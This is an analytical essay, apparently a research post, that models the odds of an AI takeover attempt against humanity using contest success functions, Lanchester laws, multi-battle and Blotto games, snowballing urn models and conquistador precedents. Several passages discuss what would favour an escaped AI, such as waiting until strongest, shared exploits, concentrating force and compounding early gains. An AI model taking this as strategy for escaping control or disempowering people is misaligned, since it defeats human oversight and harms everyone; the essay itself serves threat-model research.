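Liang and Zhong study the rule with a model instead of battle data. They add random fluctuations to Lanchester's square law and calculate the probabilities of the many paths a battle could take, using a method from physics for particles moved by random collisions. In their main example, 60 attackers face 20 defenders, and each side gives up after losing a set fraction of its force.

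When attackers outnumber defenders 3:1 and both sides tolerate the same fraction of losses, the battle is even if each defender is nine times as effective as each attacker. The attacker has the advantage below nine and the defender above it, and the attacker's chance of winning changes smoothly around this point. If the attacker gives up after losing 30% of its force and the defender only after losing 50%, the deterministic square law puts the break-even point at 6.1. Liang and Zhong find that the defender can keep the advantage even below that, and conclude that the 3:1 rule holds only for some combinations of relative effectiveness and tolerance for losses.

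The curve in Liang and Zhong's model is smooth largely because of how much randomness the model assumes. In the usual stochastic version of Lanchester's equations, the variance of a side's losses over a short time equals its average loss. Liang and Zhong multiply that variance by the number of soldiers on the side, which makes the standard deviation about eight times as large for 60 attackers. Their derivation also seems inconsistent, because it assigns the whole army's average loss to one soldier and then counts that soldier's variance once for every soldier.

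The extra variance makes the chance of winning in this model depend on the ratio of the two forces and not on their size. This fits Hwang's data on seventeenth-century battles better than the square-root rule does.

### Wars and international disputes

Whole countries are harder to compare than armies. Political scientists usually use the capability ratio, which combines population, industrial production, energy use, and military spending and personnel. Kenkel and Carroll, in *Replication Data for: Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, report that this ratio is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes. A measure they built with machine learning predicts outcomes better, so at least part of the failure comes from the capability ratio itself and not from luck.

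Disputes also differ from fights to the finish. A dispute can be a threat or a border clash, and many end with no clear winner. A powerful country may give way because it cares little about the issue, and most of its population and industry never enter the contest. Far more would be at stake in an AI takeover, so people would probably commit a much larger share of their resources if they noticed it in time.

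*Modeling “Effectiveness” in International Relations* (2015) instead infers countries' fighting ability from the conflicts they won and lost. This avoids having to choose a measure of power in advance, but it can't determine m. A country that beats another three times out of four could be three times as strong with an m of 1, or 1.7 times as strong with an m of 2. The study also estimates that moving first gives little advantage in wars between states but a substantial advantage in smaller disputes. If that carried over to AI, a surprise attack would help most when the conflict stayed small.

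Alliances complicate the measurement further, because each member may leave the work to the others. *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025) models this free riding and uses the results to simulate counterfactual disputes, such as the World Wars with an earlier American entry. Free riding also affects the denominator of the power ratio for an AI, because the people and institutions that would resist it are a very large coalition, and their combined resources could be much greater than their combined effort.

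### Is the true curve gradual, or is power badly measured?

If luck alone flattened the curves in these data, an m of 0.70 would mean that in one battle out of five, luck made one army more than 22 times as effective, relative to its enemy, as its numbers suggest. That is hard to believe of armies with 20,000 soldiers each, so some of the apparent luck must be real differences in strength that headcounts don't measure.

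At the other extreme, the stronger side might always win, and all the apparent luck might come from bad measurement. Suppose, for illustration, that differences in quality multiply one army's relative strength by a factor between a third and three in two-thirds of battles, and by a factor outside that range in the rest. If armies met at random and the stronger side always won, the curve by headcount would have a 10-90 range of about 17, which is much wider than a step but much narrower than 515.

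Armies' caution about unequal battles can account for the remaining difference. Suppose also that armies are one-seventh as likely to fight when one is really three times as strong as the other as when they are equal, and that this likelihood follows a bell curve in the logarithm of the strength ratio. The 10-90 range by headcount then rises to about 515, the same as in Hwang's estimate, even though the truly stronger army wins every battle. Measuring strength by headcount could therefore make a perfectly sharp threshold look like a very gradual curve.

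This does not prove the threshold is sharp, since a mixture of real luck, hidden quality and caution would give the same result. But the estimated curve gets steeper when power is measured better. Despite the risk of hindsight, the 10-90 range of about 4 from the Second World War is probably a better guide to how the odds vary with true strength than the range of 515. That range of 4 still implies a much more gradual curve than Lanchester's equations do for large forces.

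### What the estimates imply for AI

The two interpretations lead to very different expectations for an AI side that keeps getting stronger.

| Relative power of the AI side | Chance of winning if m is 0.70 | Chance of winning if m is 3.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 4% | 1 in 7 million |
| 1/10 | 17% | 1 in 2,600 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 83% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 96% | Over 99.99% |

With an m of 0.70, the AI side's relative power must double nine times to raise its chance of winning from 10% to 90%, and a 99% chance requires almost 700 times its opponents' strength. With an m of 3.42, fewer than two doublings produce the same rise from 10% to 90%. If the curve is steep in a kind of strength that people measure badly, they might still misjudge the AI side's chances even if they count chips, robots and money as carefully as historians count soldiers.

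The caution that flattens the historical curve may also work differently in an AI takeover. Humanity could not retreat from a takeover attempt, as a weak army often can from a battle. The AI side might be able to wait until its true strength was greatest. Attempts would then succeed more often than observers would expect from the visible balance of power.

The entries for ratios of 1/100 and 100 assume that the formula holds far outside the Second World War data, where no side had more than about 7.5 times its enemy's combat power. An AI side that could copy itself and speed up its work might have a much larger advantage. Battles between human armies also can't show whether a flaw shared by all the AI's copies would keep its chance of winning well below 100%. New technology could change m as well. Rotte and Schmidt divide warfare since 1600 into seven periods because weapons and tactics changed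 so much, and a war against AI would probably need its own period.

Even if someone knew m exactly, no one could tell from records of past wars how strong an AI trying to take over the world would be compared with the people resisting it. Jia and colleagues point out that results can rank two groups of contestants against each other only if members of the two groups have competed against each other. Human armies have fought one another, but none has fought such an AI.

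## Whether winning many battles makes the overall odds steeper

Most of the estimates from real wars describe single battles, but a takeover attempt could involve many. Even if luck plays a large part in each battle, it can cancel out over a long series, much as it does over many losses within one battle. A side that is slightly more likely to win each battle might then be almost certain to win the war.

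### Winning most of the battles

Suppose the AI side has a 55% chance of winning each battle, the battles are independent, and whoever wins more battles wins the war. The AI side would win a war of 101 battles about 84% of the time, and a war of 1,001 battles about 99.9% of the time.

This is the same mathematics as Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) applies to voters who influence each other. If each voter independently has a better than even chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. This holds even if some voters are better than others, as long as their average chance stays above one half. But adding much weaker voters can make the majority less accurate at first, and an AI side could similarly lower its chances by opening fronts where it is weak.

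The calculations in the table are illustrative. The last column assumes that each battle follows the raffle rule, under which a 55% chance of winning requires a 22% advantage in strength.

| Number of battles | Chance of winning most of them, at 55% each | 10-90 range for the war |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 81 |
| 3 | 57% | 17 |
| 11 | 63% | 4.6 |
| 101 | 84% | 1.7 |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 1.18 |

Near equal strength, a war of n battles is about 0.8√n times as decisive as one battle, so a war of 101 raffles is about as decisive as a single contest with m = 8.

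The curve can be steepest somewhere other than at equal strength. If the AI side had to win 60% of the battles to win the war, its 55% chance in each battle would give it a 16% chance of winning a war of 101 battles and less than a 0.1% chance of winning one of 1,001. Adding battles would therefore lower its chance of winning the war, even though it was the stronger side.

### A war that ends when one side is far enough ahead

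Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in *Multi-battle contests*, distinguish a race, won by the first side to win a set number of battles, from a tug-of-war, won by the first side to get far enough ahead. In their example, two rulers capture each other's fortresses. If the winner of each battle keeps the fortress, a ruler wins the war only by holding all the fortresses.

If the chance of winning each battle stays the same, a tug-of-war is a gambler's ruin problem, in which two gamblers bet one coin at a time until one has none left. The illustrative derivation below combines this problem with the ratio form.

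Let p be the AI side's chance of winning each battle, and let the war end when either side is i battles ahead. Take any sequence of battles that ends in an AI victory, with w losses and w + i wins. Its probability is p^(w+i) × (1 − p)^w. Now turn every win into a loss and every loss into a win. The new sequence ends in a victory for the defenders, and its probability is p^w × (1 − p)^(w+i). The first probability divided by the second is (p/(1 − p))^i, whatever w is. Every AI victory pairs up with a defenders' victory in this way, so the odds of an AI victory in the whole war are

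P/(1 − P) = (p/(1 − p))^i

If each battle follows the ratio form, p/(1 − p) equals (A/B)^m, and therefore

P/(1 − P) = (A/B)^(m × i)

So the war also follows the ratio form, with a decisiveness of m × i. If p is 0.55 and i is 10, the AI side's odds of winning are about 7.4 to 1, or 88%, and the war lasts 76 battles on average.

Needing to win many battles could greatly change what the historical estimates imply. Hwang's m of 0.70 for seventeenth-century battles gives a 10-90 range of 515 for one battle but only 1.9 for a war that requires a lead of ten battles. His m of 3.42 for the Second World War gives a range of 1.14 for a war that requires the same lead.

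However, an AI might start with much less than its opponents and have to win many battles without ever falling behind. Suppose it loses once it is a battles behind and wins once it is b battles ahead. With ρ standing for (1 − p)/p, the standard solution is

P = (1 − ρ^a) / (1 − ρ^(a+b))

For example, the AI might start with one position and its opponents with nine (a = 1, b = 9). If each battle follows the raffle rule, the AI has a 10% chance of winning overall at equal strength and needs ten times its opponents' strength for a 90% chance. The 10-90 range is therefore 10, compared with 2.4 if each side starts with five positions. The curve is more gradual because losing the first battle ends the AI's attempt.

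### What counts as victory

Kovenock and Roberson argue in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* that how the sides in such conflicts behave depends partly on how the results of the battles combine into an overall outcome. Each side's chance of winning overall also depends partly on this. The table shows illustrative calculations for five independent fronts under three possible rules for combining the results.

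| AI's chance on each front | Must win all five | Must win at least three | Must win at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 0.9% | 41% |
| 30% | 0.2% | 16% | 83% |
| 50% | 3% | 50% | 97% |
| 90% | 59% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If one side must win every battle, its opponent needs to win only one. Economists say the first side faces a weakest-link contest and the second faces a best-shot contest.

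If the AI side must win every front, or needs to win only one, adding fronts mostly shifts the curve sideways. With 100 fronts that each follow the raffle rule, an AI side that must win all of them needs 43 times its opponents' strength for a 10% chance and 949 times for a 90% chance. If it needs only one, it has a 10% chance at 1/949 of their strength and a 90% chance at 1/43. The 10-90 range is 22 in both cases, and adding more fronts barely changes it. With five fronts the range is 27, compared with 9 under majority rule.

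An AI that had to disable all resistance would need to win every battle, because any group that survived with enough people and weapons could keep fighting. But if the survivors couldn't threaten its data centres or power supply, the AI could leave them alone, and something closer to majority rule would apply.

Defenders seem to be in a much worse position if they must hold everywhere, as they often must in computer security. One unpatched server can be enough to let an intruder in. But getting into a network falls far short of taking over the world, which might also require an AI to hide, acquire resources and survive the response.

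A more realistic takeover attempt could combine the two rules. Suppose an AI has to complete three steps and can try five independent routes at each. If each route has a 30% chance of working, the AI has an 83% chance of completing each step and a 58% chance of completing all three. If defenders reduce each route's chance to 10%, the AI's overall chance falls to 7%. Under the raffle rule, the 10-90 range for this combination is about 7, so it is steeper than five fronts under either extreme rule.

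Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a similar combination for networks. To keep a communication line open, a defender must secure every point along at least one path. The attacker must break every path, but can break each one by winning a single point on it.

### Battles that share a cause

The calculations so far have assumed that luck in one battle is independent of luck in the others. But an AI might use the same exploit (a way of taking advantage of a software flaw) on every front, and defenders who found a way to block it could block it everywhere. The Lanchester models have the same problem when copies of an AI share a flaw.

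As an illustration, suppose the AI side starts a war 22% stronger than its opponents, and one shared shock then affects every battle. There is a 25% chance that the AI's methods work unusually well and triple its strength everywhere, a 25% chance that they work badly and cut it to a third, and a 50% chance that its strength stays the same. Each battle then follows the raffle rule, and the side that wins most battles wins the war.

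| Number of battles | AI's chance, independent luck | AI's chance, shared shock | 10-90 range, independent luck | 10-90 range, shared shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 54% | 81 | 128 |
| 101 | 84% | 67% | 1.7 | 10 |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 75% | 1.18 | 9.3 |
| No limit | 100% | 75% | 1 | 9 |

The first hundred battles make the curve much steeper because they average out the luck specific to each battle. Further battles add almost no steepness. The shared shock then decides the war, and more battles can't average it out because it happens only once, before they begin.

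*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this result for majority voting. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the chance that shared influences push each voter's accuracy below one half. If shared influences never push it that low, the chance that the majority is right still approaches one, but more slowly. By the paper's calculation, the vote share of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 is about as predictable as that of ten independent voters.

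Hwang's headcounts don't account for leadership, which could favor the same side in many battles because one general might command an army for a whole campaign. This is a reason to doubt that a long war would reduce the 10-90 range from 515 to 1.9.

Which side correlation favours depends on how many battles the AI must win. An AI that must win on all five fronts, with a 90% chance on each, succeeds 59% of the time if the outcomes are independent but 90% of the time if a single exploit decides them all. An AI that needs only one success in five attempts, with a 30% chance on each, succeeds 83% of the time if the outcomes are independent but only 30% if the attempts all succeed or fail together. Defenders who used identical software everywhere would therefore be less likely to suffer a breach, but any breach would be much worse.

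### When the sides choose where to fight

In a Colonel Blotto game, two sides each divide their forces among several fronts without knowing how the other has divided its own. Whichever side sends the larger force to a front wins it. Émile Borel introduced the game in 1921, but Paarporn and Marden credit Brian Roberson's 2006 work with the main breakthrough for unequal sides and three or more fronts.

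A side's expected share of the total value of the fronts rises gradually with its relative strength, even though the side that commits more to a front always wins it. Paarporn and Marden show this for the General Lotto game, a simplified version in which each side only has to stay within its budget on average. A weaker side with strength A, facing a side with strength B, can expect to win A/(2B) of the total value. An AI side with a fifth of its opponents' strength wins 10% of the value on average, one with half wins 25%, and one with five times their strength wins 90%. The 10-90 range is therefore 25, because the AI side's relative strength must rise 25-fold to lift its share from 10% to 90%. The simplified version is a good approximation to the original game when there are ten or more fronts.

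The weaker side does this well because it can concentrate its forces on some of the fronts. If it is half as strong, it can abandon half the fronts at random and match its opponent's typical force on the rest, where it wins about half the time. The stronger side can't take advantage of the empty fronts because it doesn't know which they are. The weaker side would lose this protection against an AI that could watch it prepare.

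The share of fronts a side wins is different from its probability of winning the war. The theory is much less complete when victory requires winning a majority of fronts. Paarporn and Marden report that analysts have found exact equilibrium strategies for that case only with three fronts.

There is a full solution for a defender who must hold every target. The defender picks a random amount of force and puts that same amount on each target, while the attacker puts all its force on one target chosen at random. With ten targets, the attacker has a 10% chance of success at a fiftieth of the defender's total strength, a 50% chance at a tenth and a 90% chance at half. With 100 targets, it needs only a tenth as much strength for each of these chances. In both cases, raising its chance from 10% to 90% takes 25 times as much strength. Reducing the number of critical targets from 100 to ten would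 therefore help the defender as much as multiplying its resources by ten.

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, find that when a defender has a large number of fronts to hold, its payoff falls to zero even if it has an advantage on each one, and it sometimes surrenders without a fight. In the experiment in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, attackers tended to strike at most one target, with an unpredictable amount of force, even when each target followed a lottery rule and theory predicted attacks on all of them.

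### When the sides choose how hard to fight

The sides can also respond to a steep contest by changing how much they spend. In *Primaries and the New Hampshire Effect*, Klumpp and Polborn (2005) model two candidates for a US presidential nomination who must win a majority of districts. In one of their examples, each district follows the ratio form with m equal to 1, and one candidate's money is 20% more effective than the other's.

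That candidate wins a single district 54.5% of the time. If both candidates always spent the same amount, the stronger one would win a majority of 99 districts about 82% of the time. But when they choose their spending and all the districts vote at once, the stronger one wins only 59% of the time. With so many districts, whoever spends slightly more, after adjusting for effectiveness, almost certainly wins the nomination. Each candidate therefore keeps its spending unpredictable, and the weaker one sometimes outspends the other by enough to win.

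As the number of districts grows, the stronger candidate's chance of winning approaches 1 − 1/(2ψ), where ψ is how many times as effective their money is as their opponent's. A 90% chance requires ψ = 5, so going from a 10% to a 90% chance again takes a 25-fold change in relative effectiveness. The chance of winning therefore rises gradually with relative capability, even though it is almost a step function of relative spending.

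*Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) finds that neither side randomises if n battles happen at once and the decisiveness of each is no more than 2/(n + 1). Both sides then spread their effort evenly across the battles and the results are independent, so the simple majority calculation applies. However, the limit for 101 battles is about 0.02, which makes each battle almost a coin toss. By the rule for majorities above, the decisiveness of the whole war near equal strength would be at most 0.16, so the odds of winning would rise less steeply with relative effort than in a single raffle.

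The result is very different if the battles happen one after another. In Klumpp and Polborn's example, the candidate with the 20% advantage wins a sequence of 19 districts 97% of the time, compared with about 65% if both candidates spent equally throughout. An early loss discourages the weaker candidate from spending. Even when the candidates are equal and there are only three districts, the winner of the first district spends three times as much as their opponent in the second and wins it 75% of the time.

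Konrad and Kovenock find an even sharper effect when the side that makes more effort in a battle always wins it. If each side needs ten victories, one side gives up before the first battle when the other values the final prize at least 11% more, or spends less for the same effort by the same factor. By their formulas, the 10-90 range in this advantage is about 1.16, compared with 25 if a single battle decides the contest.

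But this changes if each battle has its own prize. In their model, a side that is far behind then keeps fighting, with an even chance of winning each battle until the war becomes close again. People resisting an AI would probably value each city or power station for its own sake, so they would have a reason to keep fighting.

Discouragement also matters less when defeat is final. A candidate who drops out can use the money saved for something else, but people facing permanent disempowerment would have no later use for the resources they held back, and neither would an AI that expected its opponents to delete it.

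### When one side is divided

Park and Tegmark model AI disempowerment as a gambler's ruin between two political movements, each divided into parts. In each battle, one part of the pro-human movement, which wants to restrict AI, fights one part of its opponent. The front line then moves one part toward the losing side, and a movement loses overall when the line has passed through all its parts.

If a movement divides its strength among more parts, each part is weaker, but the movement can survive more defeats. Park and Tegmark prove that against a strong enough opponent, the movement is most likely to win if it stays undivided, and that its chance of winning falls to zero as the number of parts grows.

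The table applies their simplest formula to a pro-human movement that faces an opponent divided into ten parts. The entries are illustrative calculations.

| Parts in the pro-human movement | Its chance if the opponent is twice as strong | Its chance if the opponent is four times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 39% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.1% |

The united movement can beat a much stronger opponent because it faces only a tenth of that opponent at a time. If an opponent four times as strong were also united, the movement's chance of winning would be 20%. An AI side whose many copies acted together would therefore be much more dangerous than the table suggests. When the opponent is only twice as strong, the movement does slightly better split in two than united, because being able to survive an extra defeat outweighs the lost strength.

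The number of parts each movement is divided into also affects how steep the overall odds are. If both movements have the same number of parts, one must win that many more battles than the other to win the conflict. With ten parts each and the raffle rule in every battle, the decisiveness of the whole conflict is ten.

Park and Tegmark then ask whether the members of a movement would agree to unite. Uniting requires each member to give something up immediately, and any member can veto it. A member agrees only if the expected benefit from the higher chance of winning is greater than the sacrifice. Against an opponent four times as strong, merging two parts into one raises the chance by 21 percentage points, so a member who values victory at 100 would give up as much as 21. But a member who thinks the opponent is 100 times as strong refuses, because there seems to be almost no chance of winning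 either way. A member who thinks the opponent is very weak also refuses, because victory seems certain without the merger.

Park and Tegmark's historical cases, such as corporate campaigns that split their critics, illustrate these motives but don't test the formula. Their model also assumes that no part can reinforce another and that earlier battles don't change anyone's strength. If it is right about motives, a steeper curve would make unity harder, because members would see a benefit in joining only if they believed the two sides were closely matched.

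## Whether early gains compound into decisive advantage

Most of the many-battle models assume that each side is as strong in the last battle as in the first. But in a takeover attempt, winning a battle might make the winner stronger. An AI that breaks into a data centre can run more copies of itself, and those copies can earn money, find new software flaws and break into another data centre. Captured factories and territory could strengthen it too. This is called a snowball: winning early makes winning later more likely.

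People often confuse two claims about compounding early gains. The first is that one side ends up with nearly everything. The second is that whoever is ahead at the start nearly always wins. Either can be true without the other, and only the second makes the chance of takeover rise steeply with initial relative power.

### Snowballing in an urn

The simplest model is the Pólya urn. *On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes* (2016) describes an urn with balls of two colours. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. When the urn is used to model conflict, each draw represents a battle under the raffle rule, and the winner gains one unit of strength. The urn calculations below are illustrative.

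Suppose the AI side starts with 11 units and the defenders with 9. Each side's chance of winning a battle equals its share of all the units, and the winner adds one new unit. The AI side has a 55% chance of winning the first battle. Its chance in the second rises to 57% if it wins the first and falls to 52% if it loses. After many battles, its share settles near a fraction that depends on luck. That fraction averages 55%, the same as the starting share, and usually neither side ends up with nearly all the units.

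The AI side ends up ahead if the fraction is above one half. The chance of this is 68%, the same as the chance of getting at most 10 heads in 19 tosses of a fair coin. If the sides start with 110 and 90 units, it is 92%, the chance of at most 109 heads in 199 tosses. The leader is safer with the larger stocks because each battle then changes the balance much less.

Now suppose that each win takes a unit from the loser instead of creating a new one, and that the war ends when one side has all N units. When the AI side has i units, its odds of losing the next battle are (N − i) to i. Putting these odds into the gambler's ruin solution gives its chance of taking everything:

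P(i) = [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, i−1)] / 2^(N−1)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to get j heads in n tosses. This is the same coin-tossing probability as before, so capturing units leaves the winner with all the units but doesn't make the winner any easier or harder to predict. The AI side still wins 68% of the time when it starts with 11 units against 9, and 92% of the time when it starts with 110 against 90.

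Snowballing can make the winner less predictable. If the AI side had 11 positions to the defenders' 9 and kept a 55% chance in every battle, it would capture all the positions 91% of the time, because losses would not weaken it and it could recover from a bad start. If losses did weaken it, the chance would fall to 68%. Even with snowballing, the curve is much steeper than for a single raffle, with a 10-90 range of about 3 for a total of 20 units and 1.4 for 200, compared with 81 for the raffle.

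### When an advantage brings more or less than proportional returns

In the urn, a side's chance of winning the next battle is proportional to its stock, which corresponds to a decisiveness (m) of 1. *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* describes how the long-run outcome depends on m, whatever the starting stocks. If m is above 1, one side wins every battle from some point on. If m is above 0.5 and at most 1, both sides keep winning battles, but one eventually takes a permanent lead. If m is 0.5 or below, neither side ever does.

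The example of a side with 75% of the units shows why the change happens at 1. If m is 2, that side has a 90% chance of winning the next battle, so its share tends to grow. If m is 0.7, its chance is only 68%, so its share tends to shrink.

| Decisiveness of each battle | Long-run outcome | Leader's chance from 11 against 9 | Leader's chance from 110 against 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | One side stays ahead, but its share falls towards half | 61% | 82% |
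| 1 | The shares settle at a random split | 68% | 92% |
| 2 | One side wins every battle after some point | 79% | 99% |

If m is 2 and each side starts with one unit, one side is certain to end up with nearly everything, and each side has a 50% chance of winning. The economist Brian Arthur studied similar processes in markets, where a small early imbalance can grow until one technology dominates. *Universal function of the non-equilibrium phase transition of nonlinear Pólya urn* (2020) describes this as a random monopoly that depends on initial chance.

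Early luck matters much less when both sides start with large stocks. Oliveira (2018) proves in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* that when m is above 1, a side that holds more than half of a large total will very probably never fall far below its starting share. A theorem in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (2023) also covers sides whose units differ in effectiveness. It implies that the more strongly gains compound, the more effective a the smaller side's units must be to make up for its small start. An AI side with a tenth of its opponents' units needs each unit to be about 3 times as effective as theirs if m is 1.5, 10 times if m is 2 and 100 times if m is 3.

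Hwang's estimates of m from real battles, 0.70 and 3.42, fall on opposite sides of 1, so they don't settle whether early gains would compound. The threshold at m = 1 also assumes that every win adds the same amount. If wins take units from the loser, one side eventually gets everything, whatever the value of m.

### Papazyan's model of power accumulation

A leader can also pull away without capturing anything, if its rivals have less reason than it does to keep building power. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) models a society of competing dynasties or interest groups. In each period, they pay to add to their stocks of power, which otherwise wear away, and then compete for resources. The difference form gives each group's chance of winning. Costs are convex, so building power quickly costs more per unit than building it slowly.

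With two competitors, an extra unit of power raises a side's chance of winning by about k × p × (1 − p), where p is its current chance. If k is 4, that increase is worth 1 times the value of the prize when the sides are equal, but only 0.36 times when one side has a 90% chance. Close rivals therefore both keep building, and neither races ahead because each extra unit of power takes more resources than the last. A competitor that is far behind gains little from each step toward catching up, and may let its power decline.

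Papazyan shows that only three kinds of outcome are stable. In an equal society, everyone holds the maximum power or nobody holds any. In an oligarchy, a few competitors hold the maximum and the rest hold none. In a dictatorship, only one competitor holds any power. An unequal outcome lasts if those with power gain enough from it to make it worth maintaining, while those without it gain too little from starting to build it.

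Equality at the maximum is stable with n competitors only if

k × (n − 1)/n² > c

where c is the cost of maintaining the last unit of power. In one of Papazyan's simulations, k is 4 and c works out at 0.3. By this formula, equality can then last with up to 12 competitors but not with 13, because each one has so many strong rivals that extra power hardly helps. Dictatorships and small oligarchies can survive in societies of any size, provided that power is not too expensive to maintain.

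In this model, luck affects each contest for resources, but winning doesn't increase a competitor's power, so the starting distribution of power fully determines the society's outcome. There is a sharp threshold at which a slightly larger initial lead can tip the society from equality to dictatorship. Papazyan notes that random shocks could push a society across this threshold, and that unequal outcomes become more likely if winners gain power and losers lose it.

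Two of the model's assumptions, about patience and coalitions, matter a great deal for AI. If the competitors are patient enough, the only stable outcome is for all of them to be equal at maximum power, because the lasting benefit of power outweighs the temporary burden of catching up. States and AI systems that cared about the distant future might behave this way. Papazyan leaves coalitions to future work, so weak competitors in the model can't combine against a strong one.

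### When the lead is measured in time

In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligent AI or several will shape the future. In their simplest model, the first powerful AI attacks the second before it can protect itself. Attack time is how long the first AI needs to plan and carry out the attack, defence time is how long the second needs to prepare its defence, and lag time is how far the second is behind. The first AI wins if

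attack time < lag time + defence time

If an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 3 and the second AI lags by 15, it is ready after 18 days and survives. If it lags by 28 days, it is ready one day too late. This contest success function depends on time instead of power, and has an exact step at a lag of 27 days.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then allow for uncertainty about the three times. With averages of 30, 3 and 15 days, and standard deviations of 3, 1 and 3, the first AI has about a 0.3% chance of winning. By the same method, its chance would be 10% with an average lag of about 21 days and 90% with about 33 days. The 10-90 range in lag time is a factor of only about 1.5, and it exists entirely because the forecaster doesn't know the true times.

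Whether a lead in time becomes a growing lead in power depends on how the AIs improve. If two AIs both double their strength every month, the one that is two months ahead stays four times as strong as the other. If the doublings come faster over time, the same two-month lead produces a larger relative advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of two projects that each progress slowly for nine months and then very fast for three, until they reach superintelligence. If one starts six months earlier, it reaches superintelligence three months before the other begins its fast stage.

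Having more AIs makes it harder for one to win outright, because it has to beat each of the others before its defence is ready. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself than to attack. But the model covers only one round, so the attacker can't use one victory to prepare for the next.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think their model suits conflicts between AIs better than conflicts between AI and humanity. They expect disempowering humanity to look more like a conventional war than a cyberattack, and lag time has no natural meaning for humans. They suggest ordinary contest success functions would fit conflicts with humanity better.

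### Conquest as a precedent

Some historical conquerors started very small and won one victory after another. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo uses three of them as precedents for AI takeover. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro conquered the Aztec and Inca empires for Spain, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo argues that an AI would need neither godlike technology nor more strength than the rest of the world combined. He says the conquistadors could start small because each victory brought them allies for the next battle.

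A contributor to the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk says that 98% of Cortés's army were native allies even before the Aztecs fell, and that he then sent native armies against neighbouring empires. Others object that the local peoples were already enemies and wanted help against the strongest power in the region. If so, the Spanish gained strength from existing divisions as well as from their own earlier victories.

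Another objection is that disease helped Cortés. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, a textbook account, says that smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital in 1521 and contributed as much to its capture as military resources and strategy did. An AI might have no equivalent unless it made a biological weapon. Disease can't explain Afonso's success around the Indian Ocean, though his ships may have given him an unusual advantage there.

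The cases also provide little evidence about the odds at the outset, because Kokotajlo chose famous successes. Asked about failures, he estimates that perhaps six to twelve other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He adds that Cortés and Pizarro nearly met the same fate and that the conquistadors came close to being wiped out several times. So the cases are good evidence that a small force can snowball, but poor evidence that anyone could have predicted which one would.

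### What stops a snowball

One participant in the discussion argues that if conquest always made further conquest easier, somebody should have conquered the whole world by now. Others reply that large empires are harder to govern because messages travel slowly and subjects have less in common. By one participant's rough estimate, large premodern empires rarely grew much beyond 60 million people. The Mongol Empire reached about 110 million and split within a generation.

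Some of these limits would be weaker for an AI, whose copies could communicate almost instantly and might all want the same thing. It would still have to guard what it captured and keep it working. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which fighters only redistribute what others produce, and everyone loses a tenth of their resources each round. If nobody is left to cooperate and produce more, the total shrinks towards zero. An AI that captured a power station but couldn't maintain it would soon lose the benefit.

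Opponents can also unite before the leader gets too strong. Suppose an AI and four states each have a strength of 1. The AI fights the states in turn and absorbs the strength of each one it beats, but one defeat ends its takeover attempt. The table shows illustrative calculations using the ratio form.

| Decisiveness | States fight one at a time | Survivors unite after the first conquest | All four unite at the start |
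|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 34% | 15% | 6% |
| 3.42 | 44% | 10% | 0.9% |

Under Hwang's estimate for the Second World War, the AI is about fifty times less likely to win if the states unite at the start than if they fight separately. A coalition that forms only after the first conquest still prevents most of the later ones.

*Ruling the Roost* (Akerlof, Li and Yeo, 2024) tested whether people oppose a leader in this way. Groups of six played a game in which they repeatedly elected someone to a position of power. Each position produced income, which its holder could offer to voters in the next election. Theory predicts that if everyone cared only about their own income, the winner of the first election, chosen at random, would win all the others.

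In the experiment, winning a position made a player 12.8% to 15.8% more likely to win later elections, and the most successful player won almost half the positions on average. Players who held at least 80% of the positions faced opposition in 87.7% of elections, although theory predicted they would face none. Those who lost that dominance usually did so because voters chose a challenger who had offered them less. This is evidence both that early gains compound and that people resist dominance, but the leaders needed votes, and an AI that no longer depended on human cooperation would not face this check.

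The weaker side may also fight harder. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer 1991) models two sides that divide their resources between producing income and fighting over it. The poorer side has less to lose from giving up production, so it puts a larger share of its resources into fighting and often narrows the gap. The richer side pulls further ahead only if conflict is decisive enough.

Suppose one side has 300 units of resources, the other has 100, and each unit not spent on fighting produces one unit of income. If m is 1, each side spends 100 on fighting and gets half of the remaining 200. The richer side began with three times as much but ends with the same income. If m is 2, the richer side gets 62% of the income, and it gets more than its original 75% share of resources only if m is above about 3.4. *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998)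 found support for the paradox in 24 experiments with 279 people.

The paradox depends on the richer side having better uses for its resources than fighting. Companies and governments would have many such uses, so a weak AI might gain power while they treated it as a minor problem. But an AI that wanted only control would have no reason to hold back once it became stronger than them.

### An AI that starts small

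An AI that escaped its developers' control would probably begin with few resources, and snowballing makes its first battles especially important. As an illustration, suppose it starts with one of ten units, each win captures another unit and each loss costs it one. Its units are w times as effective as the defenders', and each battle follows the raffle rule. Extending the earlier formula, its chance of taking everything is

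P = (w / (1 + w))^9

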